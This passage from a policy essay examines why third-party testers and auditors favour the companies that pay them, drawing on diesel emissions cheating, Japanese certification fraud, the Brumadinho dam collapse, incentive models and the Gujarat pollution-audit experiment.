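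The comparison makes the new cars look somewhat better than they are, because their results come from an approval test, while the averages they are compared with come from general driving. Manufacturers can tune cars to the RDE test's boundaries, as they once did to the laboratory cycle, and NOx emissions may remain high outside those boundaries. This is a reason to test cars on the market in colder weather and with harder driving than the approval test allows. Still, to pass a test on public roads, a manufacturer must at least fit equipment that works there, which the old test did not require.

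Cars already sold improved much less. Most EU recalls updated the cars' software. When Austrian, German and Swiss motoring clubs tested nine recalled vehicles on a simulated motorway drive, NOx had fallen by only 25% on average, to about 590 mg/km. The sample is small, but the result suggests that cars should be tested again after a mandated repair.

The new laboratory test also gave manufacturers a reason to overstate carbon dioxide emissions. The EU planned to set future targets as percentage cuts from a 2021 baseline, so a carmaker that declared high emissions beforehand would have an easier target later. In 2018 the Commission examined 114 newly approved vehicles and found that manufacturers' declared values were about 4.5% higher on average than measured values, and 15% higher in one case. It responded by calculating the baseline from measured values.

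### Falsified tests in Japan

Japanese carmakers run many certification tests themselves and submit the data to the government. In April 2023, after a whistleblower came forward, Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, admitted to tampering with cars for side-collision tests. That December, an outside committee appointed by the company reported 174 irregularities in 25 kinds of test, involving 64 models and three engines. In some tests, staff had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's sensors.

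The transport ministry then told other manufacturers to search their records. In June 2024 it announced that Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha had reported irregularities in a total of 38 models. Toyota said that in one rear-collision test it had used a heavier barrier than the rules prescribed, which would make the test harder to pass. The number of cases is a poor measure of how much cheating went on, because the irregularities varied in kind and because the number depends on how hard each company looked.

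On-road emissions tests could not have caught any of this, since most of the cases concerned crash safety. Market checks might not have caught it either, because a car that would have passed an honest test will also pass a later one, even if its original test record was false. To detect the false records, authorities would have had to witness the tests, inspect the raw data or hear from someone inside the company.

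### What counts as a defeat device?

Volkswagen's software was an easy case because it was designed to recognise the test. Many other diesels reduce their emissions control in certain temperatures or driving conditions, and their makers say this is lawful. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reported that the High Court in London ruled in July 2026 on 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën, in litigation covering roughly 1.6 million claims. The judge, Sara Cockerill, rejected the claimants' argument that a car's emissions should hardly differ inside and outside the test. She held that a device is a defeat device only if it has the intentional or impermissible purpose of making the emissions controls work differently when it senses the test cycle.

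The judge rejected most of the claims under that definition. She found no defeat device in the Ford, Renault or Nissan vehicles, but found one linked to coolant temperature in some Mercedes cars and another linked to fuel injection in some Peugeot-Citroën cars, according to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026). The claimants' lawyers said her reading of the law was much narrower than the one applied elsewhere in Europe.

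A definition of cheating that depends on the software's purpose is hard to enforce, because a regulator must show why engineers wrote the software as they did. An on-road emissions limit avoids this problem because a car that exceeds it in a valid test fails, whatever its maker intended. For the older cars in the London case, the question of purpose can still be appealed, and the court set a separate trial on damages for October 2026.

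## Why would a tester side with the company it tests?

On-road tests and factory visits help a tester who wants to find faults, but they help much less if the tester would lose money by reporting one. The engineer with the overheating heater already had the evidence she needed, but reporting the fault could have lost her laboratory a client that brought in a third of its income.

### What an honest report costs

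A simple model with made-up numbers can illustrate how strong the pressure on such a laboratory is. The model is not a result from the literature.

Suppose a laboratory earns a profit of π = $200,000 a year from one manufacturer and has just found that the manufacturer's product fails. If it reports the failure, there is a chance q = 0.5 that the manufacturer takes its business elsewhere. The laboratory values a dollar due in a year at δ = 0.9 dollars today, so next year's profit is worth $180,000 now, the following year's $162,000, and so on. These future profits add up to δπ/(1 − δ), or $1.8 million. With a 0.5 chance of losing them, an honest report costs the laboratory $900,000 on average.

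A false pass keeps the client but may come to light. If p is the chance of discovery and L is everything the laboratory then loses, a false pass costs it pL on average. A laboratory that cares only about money will report the failure if

pL ≥ qδπ/(1 − δ)

L must be at least $45 million if the chance of discovery is 2%, but only $4.5 million if it is 20%. Many laboratories do not have $45 million to lose. If this one could lose at most $5 million, the chance of discovery would have to be at least 18%.

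Reforms change different terms. In the table, p is 2% unless a row gives another value.

| Change | Term affected | Smallest L that keeps the laboratory honest |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $45 million |
| The client also buys consulting, worth $400,000 a year in profit | π rises to $600,000 | $135 million |
| Back-checks expose one false pass in five | p rises to 20% | $4.5 million |
| A public body assigns testers, so an honest failure rarely loses the client | q falls to 5% | $4.5 million |
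| The laboratory must give up the client after three more years | Only three years of profit are at stake | $12.2 million |

Fines, liability and the loss of a licence raise L. A delay makes these penalties less effective, because the laboratory discounts future penalties as it does future profits. If a false pass is discovered only after five years, the $45 million in the first row rises to about $76 million.

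The model leaves out effort, error and conscience. A laboratory can avoid finding failures by testing less thoroughly, and then it has none to hide. An honest laboratory can also pass a bad product by mistake, and a licensor that cannot distinguish mistakes from concealment will punish it too. Many engineers would report the failure whatever the consequences for them, so the condition describes what it takes to keep a tester honest if it cares only about money.

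### Collusion

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied organisations in which a supervisor watches an agent on behalf of a principal. In safety testing, the tester is the supervisor, the manufacturer is the agent and the licensor is the principal. Tirole's central point is that coalitions within such a hierarchy can greatly reduce both the effort put into supervision and the information that reaches the principal.

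A manufacturer can win a tester's silence without an illegal payment, because a renewed contract can have the same effect as a bribe. To break up the coalition, the licensor has to make an honest report worth at least as much to the tester as whatever the manufacturer would offer for silence. A manufacturer with a $50 million product launch at stake could offer far more than another year's testing fees, so the $900,000 in the example may be too low.

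*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover the supervisor's effort. Besides the usual collusion, in which the supervisor misreports what it finds, the agent can pay the supervisor beforehand not to look. This second kind should be harder to prove, because there is no suppressed result for an investigator to find. The paper shows that the principal can ignore it when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. A licensor should therefore worry about it most where tests are slow and expensive.

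### When reputation is enough

The usual defence of client-pays testing is that a tester needs a good reputation to stay in business. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, worked out when this is enough to keep a certifier honest. A certifier that takes a bribe gains once but puts its future income at risk, so it stays honest only if that income is large enough. Honest certification therefore requires high prices, possibly higher than an ordinary monopolist would charge. It also favours large certifiers, so strongly that the market tends towards a single one.

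This seems to contradict the table, in which higher profit from a client makes the laboratory less honest, but the two cases involve different risks. The certifier in Strausz's model loses income when people stop trusting its certificates, while the laboratory loses income when it annoys its client. The same tester can face both risks.

Suppose the laboratory in the example has N clients, each as profitable as the first, and would lose all of them if a false pass were discovered. L is then N × $1.8 million. The profit and the discount factor cancel out, and the condition becomes pN ≥ q. The laboratory needs at least 25 clients to stay honest if the chance of discovery is 2%, and at least three if it is 20%.

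Concern for reputation restrains a tester only if clients leave once it is caught favouring the companies it tests. They will leave if their own customers read certificates and care who issued them. But a manufacturer that needs a certificate because the law demands one can keep using a discredited tester for as long as the licensor accepts its reports, and a manufacturer with a weak product may even prefer it. Reputation also does little where faults take decades to appear, or where nobody can trace an accident back to a test. In such markets the licensor has to punish the tester by withdrawing its licence.

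Licensors find it harder to discipline testers when there are only a few of them. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms were left to audit America's big companies. Testers know that if a licensor closes one of four, manufacturers may be left with nobody to test their products.

A larger penalty does not always increase trust. *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, by Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, models certifiers who can make honest mistakes. In the model, making certifiers more liable reduced outsiders' trust when organisations had to buy certification at almost any price, as they do when the law requires it. Making the organisation liable for false statements strongly deterred it from making them.

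### Shopping for a lenient tester

A manufacturer that can choose among testers with different standards can get a lenient verdict without corrupting anyone. The best-known theory of this concerns credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Borrowers who issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings. After many top-rated securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008, Bolton, Shapiro and Freixas, in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled competition between agencies in a market with three problems: agencies may understate risk to win business, issuers can buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value.

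Agencies in the model inflate ratings more when more investors are trusting, or when they would lose less by being caught. Both conditions are more likely in a boom, when few loans go bad. More competition can make the problem worse, because it gives issuers more ratings to choose from. Competition improves most services because customers want the best quality, but the issuers who pay for ratings want the highest grade.

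Safety testing probably has even more trusting users than finance does, since hardly anyone who buys a heater knows which laboratory tested it. But many safety tests have a numerical limit, which leaves less room for leniency than a rating, where experts can reasonably disagree about the forecast. Shopping for a tester should matter most where the tester has to use judgement.

The remedies that Bolton and colleagues favour for credit ratings would apply quite well to safety testing. Issuers would pay before an agency proposes a rating, so the fee could not depend on the grade. They would also have to disclose every rating, including those they did not buy, and a regulator would oversee the agencies' methods. OSHA's rule on switching laboratories is a partial version of the disclosure requirement.

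There is still a case for letting the manufacturer initiate certification. Stahl and Strausz (2012), in *Certification in Concentrated Markets*, compared markets in which the seller commissions a certificate with markets in which the buyer does. A seller knows whether its product is good, so its willingness to pay for a test is itself evidence of quality, whereas a buyer uses the test to inspect the product. They conclude that society does better when the seller initiates certification, other things being equal, but the risk of capture may differ between the two arrangements. The argument also weakens when certification is compulsory, because sellers of bad products then have to apply as well. A manufacturer can request a test without choosing the tester.

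### Bias without bribery

In the cases so far, the tester knew that the product had failed. Research on company auditors suggests that testers may often convince themselves that it passed. US law requires publicly traded companies to have an outside auditor check their financial reports, and the company pays the auditor. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) describe a process they call "moral seduction", in which pressure to slant conclusions builds up gradually and most professionals do not notice its effect on them. These professionals think their decisions are justified and their critics are ignorant.

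Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested part of this on 139 auditors from one of the four large firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's figures complied. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half read that they were working for an outside investor who was thinking of putting money into the company. The researchers left nine auditors out of the analysis at those auditors' request.

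Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor (p = 0.037). The auditors' own figures for each case also favoured the company more when they imagined working for it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The gap is notable because the manipulation was weak. No real client existed, nobody had to justify an answer, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The participants had also recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, so they had reason to be careful. But the experiment cannot show which group was biased, because an auditor working for a nervous investor may be too strict.

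It also cannot show whether the auditors knew they were favouring their clients. To test this, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspapers and on campuses. In groups of four, they played the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser to each. The advisers gave a public opinion of the company's value and then a private one, which only the researchers saw. They earned an extra $3 if the private figure came within $3 million of the $14 million valuation given by eight professors. An adviser who was only trying to please a client should have given an unbiased figure in private. The private valuations leaned the same way as the public ones, which suggests that the advisers believed them. The reward was small, though, and students playing a game may not behave like licensed engineers.

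If this kind of bias is common, penalties will work less well than the honesty condition implies, because a tester who sincerely thinks the sensor was loose does not believe she is risking a penalty. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Max Bazerman told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that people who see the problem as deliberate corruption expect to solve it with exhortation and sanctions, neither of which removes an unconscious bias. Lowering q or π might remove it, because it takes away the tester's reason to hope for a pass.

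According to Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, their critic Nelson wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. They replied that doing nothing was riskier. The experiments are better evidence that a bias exists than of how large it is in real audits, so the case for reform also needs evidence from the field, where researchers have compared different ways of choosing and paying testers.

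### Ties beyond the testing fee

Consulting is the most obvious further tie, since it tripled the laboratory's potential loss in the table. Bazerman testified that in some cases the big accounting firms earned up to 70% of their revenue from such services. In 2000 the SEC proposed to ban auditors from selling many of them to the companies they audited. The firms lobbied hard, and the final rule let most of this work continue as long as companies disclosed what they paid. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed a ban in 2002, but it left out important services such as tax advice. Auditors had argued that consulting helped them understand complicated clients. This may well be true, in which case a ban could leave them with a poorer understanding of those clients.

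Familiarity can bias a tester even when no money is involved. An engineer who has worked with the same people for ten years may give them the benefit of the doubt because they have usually been right. The 2002 law required the partner in charge of an audit to rotate every five years but let the accounting firm keep the client. Moore and colleagues point out that this ends the personal relationship but not the commercial one. In the model, the new partner would still have the same $200,000 a year to protect.

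The person who signs a test report may hope to work for the manufacturer one day, perhaps at a much higher salary, and a reputation for being difficult could hurt her chances. Paying the laboratory from public funds would not remove this incentive. A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce it, but might also discourage good engineers from becoming testers.

A tester also depends on the manufacturer for access to documents, prototypes and staff. If the law does not guarantee access, the manufacturer can answer a tough tester's questions slowly or choose a different tester next time. This can influence even an unpaid tester, such as a university group that needs the data for its research.

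### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. The dam held back tailings, the wet waste left after ore processing, and the mud killed 272 people, counting two unborn children. The mine belonged to Vale, a Brazilian company. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had declared the dam stable.

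Mine owners had to submit such a declaration to Brazil's mining agency twice a year and stop operating any dam that lacked one, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). A refusal would therefore have cost Vale far more than a new inspection. TÜV SÜD based its certificate on a safety factor of 1.09, according to a news agency report, *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). A safety factor is a structure's calculated strength divided by the load on it, so 1.09 means a margin of 9%.

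#### What the accusers allege

State prosecutors say the declaration was false and that TÜV SÜD's staff knew of the danger. They rely partly on internal e-mails from May 2018, which they say suggest that the Brazilian employees and a German manager knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. The prosecutors also say other certifiers had already pointed out risks. If so, Vale got its declaration after less favourable opinions, which would look like shopping for a lenient tester.

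Victims' families and survivors are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich. According to Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026), they say that TÜV SÜD employees worried in the same month about losing contracts with Vale if the company refused to certify some of Vale's structures. This would be unusually direct evidence of capture, since testers seldom write down that an honest report might lose them business. The claimants also accuse TÜV SÜD of applying a lower safety standard than Brazilian law and international norms required.

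#### What TÜV SÜD replies

TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. In a statement to Estado de Minas, it said that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, that the declarations complied with the law and technical standards, and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems. It added that the German parent company was not involved in the declarations. It also says that nobody has conclusively shown that the certificate caused the collapse.

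The cause is in dispute in Brazil too. A federal police report concluded that drilling, which injected water into the dam, set off the collapse. Lawyers for the accused engineers argued that this differed from the original charge, which said that the dam's material turned liquid without a specific trigger. Even if drilling did set off the collapse, the claimants can answer that without a certificate there would have been evacuations, limits on operations and warnings to people nearby.

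#### What the courts have decided

No court has yet ruled on whether the declaration was knowingly false. In Brazil, 16 people face charges of aggravated homicide and environmental crimes, while Vale and TÜV SÜD face only environmental charges. According to Itabira Online, 11 of the 16 are linked to Vale and five to TÜV SÜD. Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho* reported that on 16 June 2026 the Superior Court of Justice unanimously refused to stop the cases against three TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale. The court found the charges adequate and left the technical dispute to the trial. Witnesses are due to testify until March 2027, when questioning of the defendants should begin.

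Boa Vista Agora's *STJ autoriza retomada de ação contra ex-presidente da Vale* (2026) reports that the same court had reopened the case against Vale's former president in April 2026, two years after a regional court ended it for lack of evidence. In December his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to overturn the reopening, according to Pedroso de Campos's *Ex-Vale aciona STF para trancar ações por Brumadinho* (2026).

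In Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are claiming more than €600 million under Brazilian law. The court scheduled hearings with three TÜV SÜD engineers for December 2026 to ask what risks they had identified and what they based the declaration on. It has also appointed a dam expert to judge whether a safety factor of 1.09 was enough. The engineers may have known that the declaration was false, talked themselves into a low standard because they feared losing the contract, or made a technical judgement unrelated to Vale's business. An e-mail about lost contracts would fit either of the first two explanations but would not by itself rule out the third.

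Último Segundo expects no ruling before 2027. A separate German criminal inquiry has moved so slowly that it may run out of time. Prosecutors attribute the delay to the complexity of the case and the need to obtain and translate Brazilian documents. At the discount factor used above, a penalty imposed eight years after a false pass deters a tester less than half as much as the same penalty imposed immediately.

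## Does it matter who chooses and pays the tester?

Penalties that come late deter testers only weakly, so it matters whether a licensor can remove the tester's reasons for pleasing the client. The best evidence that a licensor can do this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of several hundred factories, then had independent engineers measure the pollution again. Research on car inspections, credit ratings and factory audits mostly supports the same conclusion, but it relies on existing differences between markets rather than on an experiment.

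### Gujarat's audits before the experiment

In 1995 farmers sued the state of Gujarat for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering polluting industries to undergo outside audits, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's regulator, certified the auditors, but each factory hired and paid its own.

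*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes rules that looked strict on paper. An audit team needed four members with suitable degrees and a new certificate every two years. It visited each factory three times a year to measure pollution, and could audit at most 15 factories. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports, and could cut off the water and electricity of a factory that submitted no audit.

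Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the scheme, cost about $800 to carry out (at 50 rupees to the dollar), but factories that reported paying for an audit paid about $480 on average. Some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The three-year limit did not help much, presumably because an auditor that lost one factory could use its reputation for leniency to win another.

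### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, in Gujarat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The other 240, the control group, continued to hire and pay their auditors as before.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, and the factory had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised for the study. The fee was enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit.

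Engineering colleges also back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Their staff arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The colleges were also certified auditors, but for a different class of factory, so they did not compete with the firms they were checking. Auditors knew that someone might check their work, though in the first year the researchers announced no penalty for inaccurate readings.

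In the second year, the researchers began paying auditors for accuracy. They scored each auditor by how far its readings differed from the back-checks, averaged over several water and air pollutants. The more accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. The average fee was still $900.

To compare the two groups, the researchers also needed to know the true pollution levels at control factories, so near the end of the second year they sent the colleges to a sample of those factories too. The auditors there did not expect the visits, and the results did not go to the board.

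### What the auditors reported

The clearest example is soot and dust from boiler chimneys, for which the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported that only 7% of factories exceeded it, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where a factory looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The back-check readings showed no such cluster. The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

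| Measure | Control group | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Average amount by which auditors understated pollution, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | About 0.09 standard deviations |

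A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so researchers can use it to combine pollutants measured in different units. The third row shows that the new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors under those rules still reported too many readings just below the limit.

Pollution changes from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker will often disagree, but the auditor's reading should be the higher one about as often as the lower. A more serious worry is that the factories knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checker was. A factory could run its filters for the auditor and switch them off afterwards, in which case it would have deceived the auditor rather than captured them. This may explain some of the gap between audits and back-checks in both groups. It cannot easily explain why the gap differed between the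 groups, because factories in both knew the audit dates in advance, and those facing a stricter auditor had more reason to clean up for the day.

Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues could compare a firm's reports on factories that had hired it with its reports on factories it had been assigned to. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Comparing audits directly with back-checks within the same firms showed a similar pattern, but with fewer data the result was not statistically significant.

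### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at factories in both groups. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, reports a 28% reduction.

Nearly all of the fall in pollution was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The fall also came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Moderately dirty factories probably cut less because they had little to fear from an accurate report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded it more than tenfold.

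The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few control factories had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping because the same factories had polluted heavily before and also had high readings for other pollutants. They tentatively estimate about $1,300 in costs and $7,300 in benefits per factory, but warn that this rests on strong assumptions about the harm that pollution does.

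A parallel trial tested a more obvious remedy: extra inspections, carried out by retired employees of the board. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to 3ie, gives preliminary results. Inspections rose from about two to four a year per factory, and the board cited more factories for violations. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The researchers think factories did not worry much about inspections because there were still several steps between an inspection and a sanction.

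### Which part of the package worked?

We cannot tell from the experiment how much each change contributed, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. There were too few factories to test the changes separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories still chose their auditors, a back-checked auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency. An auditor assigned at random and paid $200 could not afford to take the samples.

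Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the change. The researchers estimated that taking readings instead of inventing them cost an auditor about $520 more per factory, while the average fee rose by only about $420. If nobody had been checking, many auditors would have made more money by accepting the new fee and continuing to invent readings.

The effect of the accuracy bonus is easier to isolate because the bonus started a year after the other changes. During the first year, reported pollution at factories under the new rules gradually fell, probably because the factories were cleaning up. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. This suggests that paying for accuracy made auditors more honest than they already were under assignment, fixed fees and back-checks.

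This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random. More audit firms took part under the new rules in the second year than in the first. The researchers had also shown each auditor how its first-year readings compared with the back-checks, and some auditors may have become more careful because they now knew how closely someone was checking their work. The jump is in reported pollution, not in accuracy, because no back-checks took place at control factories in the first year. The result also doesn't show whether a bonus would work for auditors that the factories had chosen themselves.

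Back-checks may matter in their own right. Auditors did not expect back-checks at control factories, but after one took place, the audit firm involved reported more accurately on its other control factories. In terms of the honesty condition, the firm had learned that its chance of discovery was higher than it had thought.

### What Gujarat kept

The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. A court had to approve the changes because a court had created the audit scheme, and this took until 2015. Software now assigns auditors to factories across the state, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials can influence who audits whom. Factories still pay their auditors, but they pay a fixed fee and cannot choose the auditor.

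Gujarat did not keep the back-checks. 3ie found that in 2019 officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the board had adopted the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later. No official gave 3ie a reason, but it suggests that the cause may be a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Gujarat therefore runs a system that the experiment did not test, in which auditors have less to gain by pleasing a factory but little chance of being caught inventing readings.

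The Comptroller and Auditor General of India (CAG), which audits public bodies, later examined 26 of the scheme's reports from 2017–18 and 2018–19. The reports covered power stations, refineries and cement works as well as textile plants. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, notes that data in the reports did not match the board's own inspections or the readings of automatic monitors. Only six of the 26 reports estimated the total pollution emitted, and five of those estimates were wrong because units were not converted. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and it did not publish the reports.

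The mismatches may have innocent causes, such as measurements on different days, and CAG does not say whether the auditors' figures were too low. But an auditor who leaves out a required calculation or gets the units wrong, and hears nothing about it, learns that nobody reads the report closely. The board was poorly placed to read reports closely because the state had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018, although the number of industries it supervised had more than tripled in about a decade.

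Regulators in two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of Gujarat's scheme but kept their existing rules, under which factories certify their own compliance once a year. Neither state had a body of licensed auditors to assign.

India has since adopted national rules, the Environment Audit Rules of 2025, under which auditors are assigned to projects at random and may not accept gifts or audit a company they have advised, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing an agency to carry out functions under the rules, and published a list of eligible bidders.

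Critics think the rules leave out what made the experiment work. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that Indian audits also need repeat audits where the risk is greatest and pooled fees, so that companies do not pay their auditors directly. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that the distorted incentives remain and that the government keeps wide discretion over what to do with an audit. It suggests, among other things, that regulators review a random subset of audits within a fixed time.

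### When car inspectors compete

Gujarat's control group showed what can happen when auditors compete for clients, but not whether more competition makes the problem worse. Vehicle inspections are a good way to study this because thousands of garages do the same test and drivers can switch garages.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. The researchers could not observe the inspections directly, so they inferred leniency from each station's pass rate. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed, which is the pressure that the honesty condition describes. Competition was not randomly assigned, so differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of the pattern, but the lost customers make a commercial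 explanation more convincing.

Oliva's *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (2015) looked for outright bribery in Mexico City's car emissions tests. A dishonest technician could test a clean "donor" car and record the result under a dirty car's registration. Using the same donor for several customers would make consecutive results suspiciously alike. Oliva used this similarity to detect cheating and estimated that nearly a tenth of owners of older cars had paid a bribe, typically about $20. Similar readings are only indirect evidence, but a licensor can look for them in records it already holds.

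Sweden ended a monopoly on vehicle inspection in 2010 and let companies compete, which allows a comparison over time. Habte and Holm reported in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* that stations facing more competition became more lenient. Sweden is a rich country with little everyday corruption, so weak institutions cannot fully explain the results from India and Mexico.

A monopoly may still serve drivers poorly, because a single tester has little reason to open on Saturdays or keep its queue short. A manufacturer waiting to launch a product would lose far more from a delay than a driver does. The Gujarat design partly avoids the choice between monopoly and competition, because it keeps many testers but stops them from competing on leniency. They no longer compete on speed either, so the licensor would have to set deadlines and could give late testers fewer assignments.

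### Who pays for a credit rating

In the 1970s, credit rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issue bonds. Standard & Poor's made the switch in 1974, a few years after its rival Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Standard & Poor's ratings before and after its switch, using Moody's ratings of the same bonds as a benchmark. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to the level of Moody's.

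The increase in ratings came on the bonds where Standard & Poor's had the most to gain, those that were expected to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit. A general change in its methods would probably have affected other bonds too. But the higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, because the agency may have been too strict before.

Becker and Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the ratings issued by Moody's and Standard & Poor's rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default. The worse predictions are the more important finding, because healthier companies might explain higher ratings but not less informative ones.

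Duflo and colleagues mention two further studies. Strobl and Xia compared a credit rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex securities, and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged more accurately than the team handling new business. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. This suggests that a tester could reduce commercial pressure somewhat by separating the staff who make the final judgement from those who win the work.

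### Factory and carbon-offset auditors

Large retailers often require their suppliers to undergo audits of working conditions. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when someone else did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience.

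These figures don't prove bias, because nobody knows how many violations each factory really had. A supplier that pays for its own audit may be better run, and a factory may have fixed its problems since the auditor's last visit. Still, the results on training suggest that an independent auditor can miss violations through inexperience. A licensor that assigns unfamiliar auditors to avoid cosy relationships may lose some of the knowledge that helps an auditor find faults.

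Carbon offsets are a harder case. A company that wants to compensate for its emissions buys credits from a project that claims to have prevented emissions elsewhere, for instance by protecting a forest. The project chooses and pays the auditor who has to confirm this claim. *Auditors Can't Save Carbon Offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025) argues that audits have not prevented projects from greatly overstating their benefits, and that more auditing of the same kind will not either. Buyers have little reason to complain, since an exaggerated credit is usually cheaper and looks just as good in a company's accounts.

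Paying auditors independently would solve only part of this problem. To judge a forest project, an auditor has to estimate how many trees would have been cut down without it, and nobody can measure that. A back-checker could only make a second estimate. If the rules for calculating credits are too generous, even an auditor with no commercial motive will approve inflated claims.

### Problems with assignment and central payment

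Random assignment can send a factory an auditor who does not understand its machinery. Gujarat limited this risk by classifying factories according to how much they might pollute, and allowing only engineering colleges and similar institutions to audit the most polluting class. A product licensor could likewise choose at random only from laboratories accredited for the particular test. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it does in financial auditing. A long assignment gives tester and client time to grow close, but a client that cannot renew the contract has less to offer the tester in return for a favourable report.

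An assigned auditor also has power over a factory that cannot dismiss it. The auditor might demand money for a good report, or even for an accurate one. A fixed fee stops the auditor from openly charging more, and back-checks make it riskier to invent a violation, but the factory would also need a way to appeal. In an ordinary market where the client pays, the factory has some crude protection because it can switch auditors.

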